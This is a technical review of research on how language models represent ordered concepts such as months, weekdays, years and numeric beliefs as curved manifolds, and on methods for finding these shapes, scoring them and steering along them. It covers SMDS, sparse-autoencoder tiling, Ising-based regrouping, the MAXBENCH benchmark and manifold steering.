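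In English Wikipedia, similarity does fall with distance. Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 2.7 billion words and found that the similarity of two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them and falls off roughly exponentially. For an exponential with decay length σ, on a scale where the whole cycle has length 2, the theory gives the wave with n cycles an amplitude proportional to

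√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

This always shrinks as n grows, so the leading principal components are the slowest waves. A two-dimensional plot of the months therefore shows a plain circle. The third component completes two cycles a year and bends the circle into a saddle, which explains the rise and fall that Modell and colleagues saw in Mistral's loops.

Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. The curve's components are still waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles. A linear probe can recover the year from the curve partly because a sum of sines can approximate a straight line, and the approximation improves as the probe gets more components. For a one-dimensional concept, the theory's upper bound on the probe's squared error roughly halves when the number of components doubles.

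### What is proved and what is matched

The proof assumes evenly spaced words, an exact symmetry, and an embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce the matrix M in full. Karkada and colleagues computed their Wikipedia embeddings from the eigenvectors of M, without running word2vec. The good match between those embeddings and the predicted curves therefore shows that real text has nearly the right symmetry, but the claim that training produces such vectors rests on earlier work.

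The departures from symmetry are easy to explain. "May" sits off the circle of months because it is also a verb, and the researchers left it out when computing the principal components. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that those years appear with different words than neighbouring years do.

There is no such proof for large language models, because the theory does not describe how a transformer computes its activations. Karkada and colleagues instead compared the predicted shapes with residual stream activations from Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months form the predicted circle, and the years form a rippled curve. The leading components for 48 US states vary slowly across the map, as they would if similarity depended only on distance.

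The model's activations also reflect things that these word statistics leave out. Gemma 2 2B reads years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. For the states, the researchers had to skip the first component because it mostly separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. Activations also depend on context. When the prompt is only "May", its activation stays off the circle in every layer, but after "The month of the year is", it moves towards its proper place from layer to layer.

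The account fits some of the known shapes better than others. The proof does not directly cover the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because a position such as the 42nd character of a line is not a word that co-occurs with others. Kantamneni and Tegmark found strong periods of 2, 5 and 10 in how models represent numbers. If similarity simply fell with numerical distance, longer periods would dominate, so something more must produce the periods they found, perhaps a higher similarity between numbers that share a last digit. Karkada and colleagues list hierarchical concepts (a dog is a mammal, a mammal is an animal) as unexplained, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) addresses them.

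### Why a circle in a plot is weak evidence of computation

A word embedding is a table of fixed vectors. It doesn't answer questions or add months together, yet its vectors for the months form a circle. Text statistics can evidently produce this circle even when nothing uses it.

Statisticians met the same problem long before language models. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analysed how 401 members of the US House of Representatives voted in 669 roll calls. They measured how often each pair of members disagreed, then compressed the larger distances d with the formula 1 − exp(−d), because such distances are most reliable for members who vote alike. They then used multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that arranges points to match given distances. The points formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

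The horseshoe comes from the compression of distances, not from politics itself. Diaconis and colleagues explain the plot with a mathematical model in which the members stand at equal intervals along a straight line from left to right. The method would recover that line from exact distances, but it produces a curve because the compression makes all distant members look about equally far apart. The exponential in the model's formula has the same form as the one that Karkada and colleagues fitted to the co-occurrence of years.

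Smoothness in time has a similar effect. PCA finds oscillating components in any signals that vary smoothly, even if nothing in them oscillates, as Dyer and Kording explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), a commentary on work by the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn. Very different datasets can therefore have almost the same principal components. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that a random walk is enough to produce looping curves in plots of how a model changes during training. In population genetics, periodic shapes that arise only because neighbouring populations are genetically similar can obscure the traces of real migrations, according to Frichot, Schoville and colleagues in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (2012).

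*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) notes that each component of these "phantom oscillations" typically has its own frequency, and that lower frequencies explain more of the variance. The theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts this pattern for months and years. Finding it in a model's activations is therefore good evidence that the model represents nearby months as similar, and a closed ring also shows that December is about as close to January as January is to February. Evidence that the model computes with the ring has to come from interventions such as those by Engels and colleagues, because GPT-2 has the ring but cannot do weekday arithmetic.

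### Removing the evidence about months

If the circle depended only on how often the months occur with one another, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in practice they edited the table. They set the co-occurrence of each pair of months to its chance level, which made all the month–month entries of M zero. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months (again without "May") still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products were close to the erased similarities.

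The information must have come from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" do the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, a hidden quantity that influences many words at once, in this case the time of year t. Each seasonal word i has a favourite time tᵢ, and its probability rises and falls around it:

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

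Here g is a bump centred on zero that averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently given the time of year t, averaging over t makes the co-occurrence of any two seasonal words depend only on the gap between the times when they are most common. The translation symmetry therefore follows from the model instead of being assumed.

The model also explains why the circle of months survives when the entries for pairs of months are erased from the table. There are only 144 such entries, however large the vocabulary is, while the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, N. For large N, erasing the entries therefore hardly affects the leading eigenvectors. An embedding with far fewer dimensions than words keeps the large patterns but doesn't reproduce the erased entries. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce them accurately, so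 the circle would lose this protection.

Further tests fit this explanation. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not put the months in order. The reconstruction error fell as the researchers added more helper words, and it fell faster with seasonal words than with random ones. All of these tests used word embeddings, and Karkada and colleagues did not train a large language model on text with the month pairs removed.

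### Similar geometry in separately trained models

If the text determines the geometry, models trained separately on similar text should have similar geometry. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared 23 base models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one comparison, they put about 300 words into the same short prompts and computed, for each model, how similar the activations were for each pair of words. In the other, they took 40 words in 100 Wikipedia passages each and computed how similar each word's activations were across its passages. They call this second structure a concept manifold, so the term means something different here than it does for weekday circles and character-count curves.

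Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1, measures the agreement between two models' tables of similarities. At the same relative depth, most pairs of models scored above 0.7 through nearly all their layers, with a modest drop near the end. The 23 models are not all independent, since Mistral AI made three of them by shrinking and distilling a larger Mistral model, and the six Pythia models learned from the same data in the same order. But the agreement also holds between families, for instance between Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

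Hu and colleagues also found that context shifts words' activations in similar ways across models. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a prompt about, for example, a word's sensory properties, and measured how closely the resulting shift resembled the shifts of other words. They then used these similarities and the other words' shifts in a second model to predict the held-out word's shift in that model. The predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled similarities. Within each model they examined closely, no single direction explained more than 15 per cent of the variation in these shifts.

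Hu and colleagues found that the language models agreed with each other much more than with word2vec or GloVe, another word embedding, and they conclude that co-occurrence does not explain the shared geometry. This result is still compatible with the findings of Karkada and colleagues. A word embedding has one vector per word, which does not change with the prompt, and this accounts for some of the gap. Hu and colleagues also sampled general vocabulary, not words that lie along a cycle or a scale. Pairwise co-occurrence may well account for the month circle and still explain only part of how a model arranges words such as "belief" and "carpet".

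CKA ignores rotation, so two models can score 1 even if every concept points in a different direction in each. It can also compare models of different widths. The finding is therefore about how concepts relate to each other, and it gives no reason to expect a probe or steering vector from one model family to work in another.

### An inference about narrow fine-tuning

Neither study fine-tuned a model, so any conclusion about fine-tuned variants is an inference. If the month circle depends on many seasonal words, a variant trained on a narrow set of texts, such as insurance contracts that pair months in unusual ways, should keep the circle's shape unless training changes how a large part of the vocabulary relates to the time of year. The agreement between separately trained models also supports this inference, because it suggests that such relations are not accidents of one training run.

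This argument does not fully cover fine-tuning. In the month experiment, the rest of Wikipedia made up for the missing text, but fine-tuning adjusts the weights using only the new text. Insurance contracts contain little about skiing or beaches that would keep the representations of those words in place. Training could also disrupt the circle directly, for example by rewarding answers that depend on a different order of the months.

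Even if the inference is right, it applies only to the circle's shape. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so word statistics cannot determine which plane the circle lies in. A fine-tuned variant starts from the base model's weights, so its circle is more likely to stay near the original plane than a separately trained model's is to lie there, but how near depends on the training.

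## Finding and measuring a manifold

To tell whether fine-tuning has moved a concept's shape or changed it, researchers have to find the shape in both models and measure how well it fits. They can do this with labelled prompts if they already have a concept in mind. Without labels, they usually use a sparse autoencoder, whose features tend to split a curve into pieces.

### From labelled prompts to a curve

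The supervised procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a concept and its values, write many prompts for each value, and record one activation per prompt at a fixed layer and token. For the weekdays, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, used 420 prompts that each give a time and a day, and read the last token's activation at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B.
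2. Average the activations for each value into a centroid. This cancels much of what differs between the prompts, such as the time of day.
3. Run PCA on the centroids and keep the leading components. Seven centroids span at most six dimensions once their mean is subtracted, so little is lost.
4. Fit a curve through the projected centroids in their natural order. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, use a cubic spline, a chain of cubic curves with smooth joins. A single coordinate s locates each point on it: s = 0 is Monday's centroid, s = 1 is Tuesday's, and s = 0.5 lies between them. For the days, one more segment joins Sunday back to Monday.
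5. Test the curve on prompts that played no part in the fit. One can project each new activation, find the nearest point on the curve, and compare its s with the true value.

The last step matters because a spline passes through every centroid whatever the data look like. Seven points can be joined in 360 different loops, and a spline fits each of them perfectly. Leaving out a whole value is a harder test than leaving out prompts, because it measures how close the curve comes to a centroid it wasn't fitted to. On an ideal circle of radius 1, a straight line from Tuesday to Thursday misses Wednesday by 0.38, so a curve has to bend outward between them to come closer.

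### Scoring rival shapes

Even a curve that passes these tests doesn't settle whether dates form a circle, a line or a set of separate clusters. Tiblias and colleagues developed Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling (SMDS) to compare such hypotheses. The researcher states each candidate shape as a rule for how far apart any two values should be. For dates, the label y runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, and four of the seven rules give these distances:

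| Shape | Rule for two labels that differ by δ | 1 January to 2 July (δ = 0.5) | 1 January to 31 December (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 1.41 | 2 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 2 | 0 |
| Clusters | 0 if the labels are equal, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1 |

SMDS then looks for a matrix W that projects the activations x into a few dimensions (three in most of the experiments) so that their distances match the rule's distances d. The objective is to minimise

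Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over all pairs of prompts. Minimising this directly is expensive, so the researchers use an approximation with two steps. Classical multidimensional scaling first turns the table of ideal distances into ideal positions, which for the circular rule lie on a circle. A regression then finds the W that best maps the activations onto those positions. The second step is an ordinary linear probe, except that its targets are points on a shape. The circular probe that Engels and colleagues used on the weekdays is a special case.

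The score comes from prompts held out of the fit. It is a normalised error called stress:

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²

Zero is a perfect fit. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher numbers are better.

Their prompts describe three people and end in an unfinished answer. One set gives each person a date and ends with "The first person that took a bus was". Others use durations, times of day, how often something happens, or events of the twentieth century. The best scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged over 500 random resamplings of the data, include the following:

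| Quantity | Line | Logarithmic line | Semicircle | Circle | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1.85 | 1.23 | 2.15 | **2.27** | 0.46 |
| Date, when the question is about the season | 6.31 | 6.23 | 6.55 | 6.52 | **6.85** |
| Duration | 1.87 | **2.94** | 2.10 | 1.87 | 1.16 |
| Year of a historical event | 1.81 | 1.74 | **1.99** | 1.71 | 0.58 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. There are only four seasons, and any shape can fit four points fairly well. With two values, comparing the shapes is uninformative. When the question was whether a month is warm or cold, every shape scored 6.31 except the circle, whose rule puts the labels 0 and 1 in the same place.

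Tiblias and colleagues found that the same shapes fit best in instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. The best shapes also mostly matched in the base versions of the three small models. This goes further than spotting a circle by eye in several models, because the study compared the same candidate shapes in each one.

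The differences in fit are often small, however. For dates in the table above, the circle has a stress of about 0.10 and the semicircle about 0.12. Ordinary cross-validation could not separate the top few shapes on most tasks, so the researchers used 500 resamplings, enough to make even a small difference statistically significant if it is consistent. The result is good evidence that the circle reliably ranks first, but not that the semicircle fits badly. The test also compares only the shapes the researchers included, so one they left out could fit better.

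Shuffling the labels as a baseline lowered the score in the same Llama model from 3.00 to 0.51 for durations and from 1.93 to 1.00 for dates. It made little difference for times of day, where the circle's score fell from 1.21 to 0.99 in Llama and from 1.04 to 0.98 in Qwen. The circle was nominally the best shape for times of day in every family, but there was hardly any structure for it to fit at the end of the prompt. The researchers found a clear circle at the token of the time itself, and they suspect that the two times in each of these prompts interfere with each other later on.

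On the logarithmic line for durations, the step from days to weeks takes up about as much room as the step from months to years. But the durations in the prompts were themselves spaced in roughly this way, so the compression could be an artefact of the dataset, as Tiblias and colleagues say.

The shape of a concept can also change within a single prompt. At the date token, the representations of dates lie on a circle. At the last token, they still lie on a circle if the question is who came first, but they form clusters if the question is about the season. Comparing a base model with its variant therefore requires using the same prompts and the same token position, because a difference in either may look like an effect of training.

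SMDS also works for surfaces. In all three small models, on prompts about where people live, a sphere fitted the representations of cities better than a flat map, a cylinder or distances along the Earth's surface. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also found a spherical representation of the night sky in larger models.

### How SAE features tile a curve

An SAE needs no labels, but it only has straight directions to work with. Place six features at 0°, 60°, 120°, 180°, 240° and 300° in the plane of a circle with radius 1, and put Monday at 0°, Tuesday at about 51° and Wednesday at about 103°. Feature values can't be negative, so the cheapest way to rebuild a point is to mix the two features on either side of it:

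| Day | Feature at 0° | Feature at 60° | Feature at 120° | Other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0 |

Each feature fires on a 120° arc, and the arcs overlap. Together, the six features rebuild the circle exactly. Someone who looked only at the feature at 60° would see it fire strongly on Tuesday and weakly on Wednesday, label it "Tuesday", and have no reason to suspect a circle. Bhalla and colleagues call this arrangement tiling. The ten character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are another example of tiling.

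Three features spaced 120 degrees apart can also rebuild every point on the circle exactly, mixing two at a time, so six are more than necessary. But a standard SAE is trained with a penalty on the sum of its feature values, and the average sum around the circle is 1.65 with three features, 1.10 with six and 1.02 with twelve. Spreading the circle over more features therefore lowers the penalty, and no term in the training objective penalizes the number of features used.

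Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes by how many features share the work:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features rebuilds every point on the shape to within a chosen error ε. The group may have no more features than the shape's subspace has dimensions.
- **Shattering:** different points use almost entirely different features, so each feature covers one patch.
- **Dilution:** the features used at different points overlap a great deal, but no small group accounts for the whole shape.

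They first trained SAEs on artificial data made by adding together points from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four features could fire at once. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with more, they became diluted.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers trained five types of SAE, with 8 or 16 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, and kept the SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. For each concept, they then picked features one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. The total variance explained kept rising well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies. None of the SAE types captured the shapes compactly, and the researchers classify the result as dilution. The full reconstruction can still be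 good, so a low FVU does not show that an SAE represents a concept compactly.

The individual features look much like those in the six-feature example. On the curve of years, some fire on years with a particular last digit, while others carry information about the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post from Goodfire, the interpretability company where the study originated, reports that a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the temperature curve and one about extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither describes a scale between them.

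### Regrouping the pieces

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping SAE features that point in similar directions. This method can fail when features tile a curve. In the six-feature example, neighbouring features have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but the features at 0° and 180° point in opposite directions even though they belong to the same circle.

Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by when they fire. For each activation, they set aᵢ to 1 if feature i fires and to −1 if it doesn't, then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

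p(a) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + Σ hᵢaᵢ)

The parameter hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j depend on each other directly, after controlling for all the other features. Two features therefore don't get a strong coupling just because they fire on nearly everything or because both are linked to a third feature.

The method looks for groups of features with strong couplings of either sign. Features that jointly span a shape fire together and have positive couplings, while features that cover separate patches of it exclude one another and have strongly negative couplings. Diluted shapes produce a mixture of both. Projecting activations onto the subspace that a group spans then reveals the shape.

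The researchers chose this measure after comparing five measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, separated the three groups most cleanly. Cosine similarity between directions failed to separate them. Cosine similarity can therefore miss a group, though nine features are a small test, and Engels and colleagues needed only similar directions to find the weekdays.

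On one SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, the method recovered temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a shape the researchers had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still describe regrouping as a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once blur the statistics, and the groups are poor when the features tile a manifold poorly.

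### A benchmark for concepts with many values

SMDS scores how well a shape fits, and the SAE studies mostly measure reconstruction. Neither shows whether the recovered object contains the whole concept and nothing else. Appapogu and colleagues test this by drawing random points from the object and observing what the model writes. While the model answers an unrelated request, they replace the activation x with

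x′ = (1 − α)x + αp

where p is the sampled point and α sets the strength. If the object represents animals, every answer should mention an animal, which they call exclusivity, and the answers together should range over many kinds, which they call completeness. A second language model rates from 0 to 2 how clearly each answer expresses the concept. For completeness, the researchers compute the entropy of the animals and of the categories mentioned, which is highest when the mentions are spread evenly. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these two ratings and two more, for fluency and for following the original request, so a method can't make up for a very low rating with a high one elsewhere.

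The benchmark covers animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years in four instruction-tuned models. It compares ten methods, six of which appear here beside simple prompting:

| Method | All six concepts, Gemma-3-1B | Days, Gemma-3-27B | Days, Llama-3.1-8B | Days, Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction (difference of means) | 1.04 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Selected SAE features | 0.99 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
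| Mixture of Gaussian clouds | 1.40 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| PCA subspace | 1.58 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| Factor analysis subspace | 1.58 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| Spline through all seven days | not applicable | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

Among the general methods, affine subspaces, which are flat subspaces that don't have to pass through the origin, consistently performed best. PCA and factor analysis (which also estimates the noise in each coordinate) both produce an affine subspace centred on the mean activation for the concept. Three other ways of choosing the subspace did about equally well. Affine subspaces also covered values absent from their training data. In Gemma-3-1B, the factor analysis subspace for animals produced 72 mentions of animals that it had not been fitted on, compared with 36 for the SAE features.

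Much of the advantage comes from centring the subspaces on the concept's mean. When the researchers moved the same subspaces to the origin, the scores dropped in all four models. In Gemma-3-1B, a shapeless cloud of points around the mean scored 1.39, though it did much worse in the other three models. The benchmark samples SAE features around the origin, so their low scores may partly reflect not being centred on the mean and are not a reliable test of the features' directions.

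The spline is the only curved shape in the benchmark, and its main test is on the days. Fitting a spline requires values with an order, which the days have but animals such as "lion", "owl" and "salmon" don't. One could join the benchmark's 30 animals into about 4 × 10³⁰ different loops, and the points between two neighbours on any of them would have no clear meaning. Years are ordered, but the method in its standard form also requires the complete sequence of values, and the benchmark's list of years has many gaps.

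Appapogu and colleagues fitted the spline to all seven days but the affine subspaces to only some of them. The spline scored highest in Gemma-3-27B, slightly above the subspaces in Qwen-3.5-4B, and below every subspace in Llama-3.1-8B. When they withheld days from the spline as well, it had no advantage over the subspaces. Its scores in the three larger models fell to 1.84, 1.69 and 1.64, level with the best subspace in the first model and below all of them in the other two.

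The benchmark is unlikely to reveal any advantage of a curve over a flat region. It counts a sample as a success if the answer names any weekday, even if that is not the day at that position on the curve. A flat region that contains the whole circle can therefore score well without keeping the days in order. Testing whether following the curve gives finer control over behaviour requires a separate experiment.

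### Whole shapes and fragments in a changed model

A fitted curve or an SMDS projection treats the shape as a whole, while each SAE feature covers one stretch of it. If further training moves the shape, the two kinds of tool can fail in different ways. In the earlier example of the ideal weekday circle, one tool is a linear map that recovers the day from the angle in the circle's plane, and the other is the set of six features that tile the circle. Training changes the activations, but both tools stay fixed.

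Suppose first that the circle rotates within its own plane by a seventh of a turn. The map now labels every day as the next one. The six features still reconstruct every point exactly, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't change, even though the feature labelled "Tuesday" now fires most strongly on Monday.

Suppose the circle tilts 30 degrees out of its plane, around one of its diameters. The map's angles are off by at most about 4 degrees. Since the days are 51 degrees apart, it still identifies every day correctly. The SAE does worse because its six features miss an eighth of the circle's variance, unless other features in the dictionary capture it. A rise in its FVU would suggest a problem with the weekdays even though the map still works.

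Training might also move only part of the shape, such as the activations for Saturday and Sunday. The features on that arc could stop activating while the rest work as before. A monitor that relies on a single feature would fail completely if that feature covers the moved arc, and would not detect the change otherwise. Averaging over the whole week would hide much of the failure on those two days.

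Training a new SAE on the variant makes the comparison even harder. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model and found that their feature directions matched only weakly, but that on activations from a given manifold, each SAE's features together encoded much the same geometry. Matching features one by one between a base model's SAE and a variant's would therefore suggest large changes even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

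## Whether behaviour changes as activations move along a manifold

A spline fitted through the seven weekday centroids also passes through every point between them, and fitting it does not show how the model would respond to an activation at one of those points. To find out, researchers move an activation along the curve while the model runs and record how the output changes. Their results bear on four separate claims about a concept's shape:

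1. Ordered geometry: neighbouring values have neighbouring centroids.
2. Causal effect: moving an activation to another value's position changes the output to match.
3. Continuity: a position between two values stands for something between them.
4. Use in computation: the model reaches its answer by operating on the shape.

Engels and colleagues showed that moving an activation from Monday's point on the circle to Thursday's causally affects the model's behaviour, but they did not test what the arcs between the days represent.

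### Following the curve instead of a straight line

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared moving activations from one value to another along the fitted curve with moving them along the straight line between the two centroids. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and steered the activation at the prompt's last token, at layer 28 of 32. The model is about to answer at this point, so they grouped the prompts by answer, with "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both counted as Wednesday. They also asked similar questions about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

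For each task they fitted two curves. One is a spline through the activation centroids, in the first 64 principal components. The other runs through the model's outputs. For the weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged these lists over the prompts with the same answer, took the square root of every probability, and fitted a spline through the results. Square roots are convenient because the ordinary distance between them is proportional to a standard distance between distributions, the Hellinger distance:

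d(p, q) = (1/√2) · ‖√p − √q‖ = √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ))

This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose the model always gave the right day a 90 per cent probability and the days before and after it 5 per cent each. The output for Tuesday would then be 0.76 from the output for Wednesday, 0.97 from Thursday's and 1 from Friday's. A little probability on the neighbouring days is enough to arrange the outputs in a loop in calendar order. If the model were always certain, all seven outputs would be at distance 1 from each other and there would be no loop, but Llama's real outputs do form one.

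Distances along the activation curve correlate strongly with distances along the output curve, and more strongly than straight-line distances between activations do. The high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. If both curves pass through the same values in the same order at fairly even intervals, the distance between two values along either curve is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them, so the correlation will be high whatever the curves' shapes.

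Wurgaft and colleagues compared two routes between pairs of values, a curve along the manifold and a straight line, using up to 50 pairs per task. They placed 50 points along each route, substituted each point for the activation in 16 prompts, and averaged the outputs. Along the curve, probability moves through the values in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumps between non-adjacent days, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes become more probable than any single value.

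A straight line between two days can pass through points that aren't close to any day. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre and between 0.81 and 1.22 from each day. The point halfway along the arc is 0.45 from both Tuesday and Wednesday.

To measure how far a route strays from the model's usual outputs, the researchers summed the distances from the outputs at all 50 points to the nearest points on the output curve, this time using −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) as the distance. They also worked in reverse, starting with a path along the output curve, searching for activations that would produce it, and checking whether those activations followed the activation curve. An R² of 1 would mean they lay exactly on that curve.

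| Task | Correlation with distance along the output curve (activation curve / straight line) | Total distance from the output curve (activation curve / straight line) | R² in the backward test (path found / straight line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
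| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The curve does better throughout, but the forward comparison is flawed. The researchers replaced only the 64 principal components of the prompt's activation when following the curve, but the whole activation when following the straight line. Some of the straight line's disadvantage may therefore come from overwriting more of the prompt's activation. The backward test compares both paths within the same 64 components and still favours the curve, although for ages the match is rather loose.

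The weekday totals are also small. If the model's usual outputs were each certain of one day, a single output split evenly between Monday and Thursday would add 0.35 to the total. A total of 0.93 over 50 points means that even the straight line stays near the output curve for most of its length. The departure is much larger for ages than for weekdays.

The output curve is interpolated, so it passes near an even mixture of Tuesday and Wednesday even if no prompt makes the model produce that mixture. The measure therefore shows that moving activations along the manifold changes the output in an orderly way, but not that the model has states for positions between the days.

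Wurgaft and colleagues also tested an arrangement that Llama could not have learned in training. They assigned ordinary words such as "film" and "rain" to the positions of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a list of 2,048 words visited on a random walk through it. From this list alone, the model learned to predict words adjacent to the current one on the grid, and its activations came to form a curved sheet. Moving the activations along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted row and left the column nearly unchanged, while moving them along the other did the reverse. A prompt can evidently create a geometry that causally affects the model's predictions.

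Fitting these curves and sheets requires knowing the order of the values in advance. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) instead learns the activation manifold from data, but still scores the results against the output curve of Wurgaft and colleagues. The tasks are also simplified in that the model's next token is always a value of the concept being steered. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to refusal, sycophancy or other behaviour that develops over a whole answer.

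### A concept with values everywhere

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studies a concept with intermediate values, unlike days of the week, where there may be nothing between Tuesday and Wednesday for a model to represent. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers, such as "533,460,689,432", drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities form a complete distribution over the next number. After about 100 numbers, this distribution closely matches the one that generated the list. Sarfati and colleagues treat the model's predicted distribution as its belief about μ and σ, and call the corresponding shapes in activation space belief manifolds.

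Activations trace a smooth, strongly bent curve in the residual stream when μ varies from 300 to 700 with σ fixed at 100, and another when σ varies from 20 to 200 with μ fixed at 500. The two curves run at right angles to each other. Other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families show similar curves. Linear probes distinguish nine values of μ with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 is less accurate on pairs farther along the curve, so no single direction measures the mean over the whole range.

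The researchers first steered the belief from a mean of 300 to 500 by moving the activation in a straight line towards the centroid for 700. When the output's mean reached 500, its standard deviation was far above 100. When they followed a spline through the centroids instead, the mean moved and the standard deviation stayed close to 100. Steering along a fixed direction given by probe weights also widened the distribution, while a path interpolated between the weights of neighbouring probes preserved its width only for means between about 300 and 500.

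The case for continuity is stronger here than for the weekdays, because a list with a mean of 350 is an ordinary input. Its activations lie between those for means of 300 and 400, and so does the centre of the model's output. However, Sarfati and colleagues describe steering activations from the last layer, where the model has almost nothing left to compute. The experiment therefore shows how the model turns a final activation into probabilities, but not whether earlier layers can use an intermediate mean that a researcher has inserted.

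A separate experiment suggests that leaving the curve is not always unnatural. After 1,000 entries, the researchers switched the source of the numbers from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The output's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The model therefore left the σ = 100 curve without any steering, and a wider distribution is a reasonable response when the evidence has just changed. An intervention should follow the curve if the researcher wants to change only the mean, but other goals may not require it.

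The mean and the spread are not independent in activation space, even though their curves are at right angles. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the centroid for a new combination of mean and spread by adding the separate displacements for each. The predicted centroids did not match the real ones, so fitting the two curves well is not enough to map the surface that contains them.

### Seven weekdays or a continuous week

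Gupta and colleagues steered around the weekday ring much earlier in the model. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", changed the activation of the day's token at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the effect at the full stop. If a is the activation, c the centroid of the day in the sentence and s(u) the point at position u on the fitted ring, they replaced a with

a + s(u) − c

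and increased u in equal steps. The effects were far from equal. Near each weekday the output hardly changed, and in the arcs between weekdays it changed quickly, so the response looks like a staircase with seven steps. The steps become more pronounced from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response, in line with the results of Wurgaft and colleagues.

On the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used, steering the day's token at layer 2 again changed behaviour in steps, while steering the answer position at layer 28 changed it smoothly, so the prompts do not explain the difference. A late intervention affects the probabilities of the day names almost directly, whereas the effect of an early one passes through many layers that can enlarge some differences and suppress others.

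Gupta and colleagues also calculated how strongly the activation at layer 28 responds to a tiny change at layer 2. Earlier work suggests that activations from real text tend to lie in regions where small changes have little effect. They found seven regions of low sensitivity, one at each weekday. These regions extend inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes, with more sensitive regions between them.

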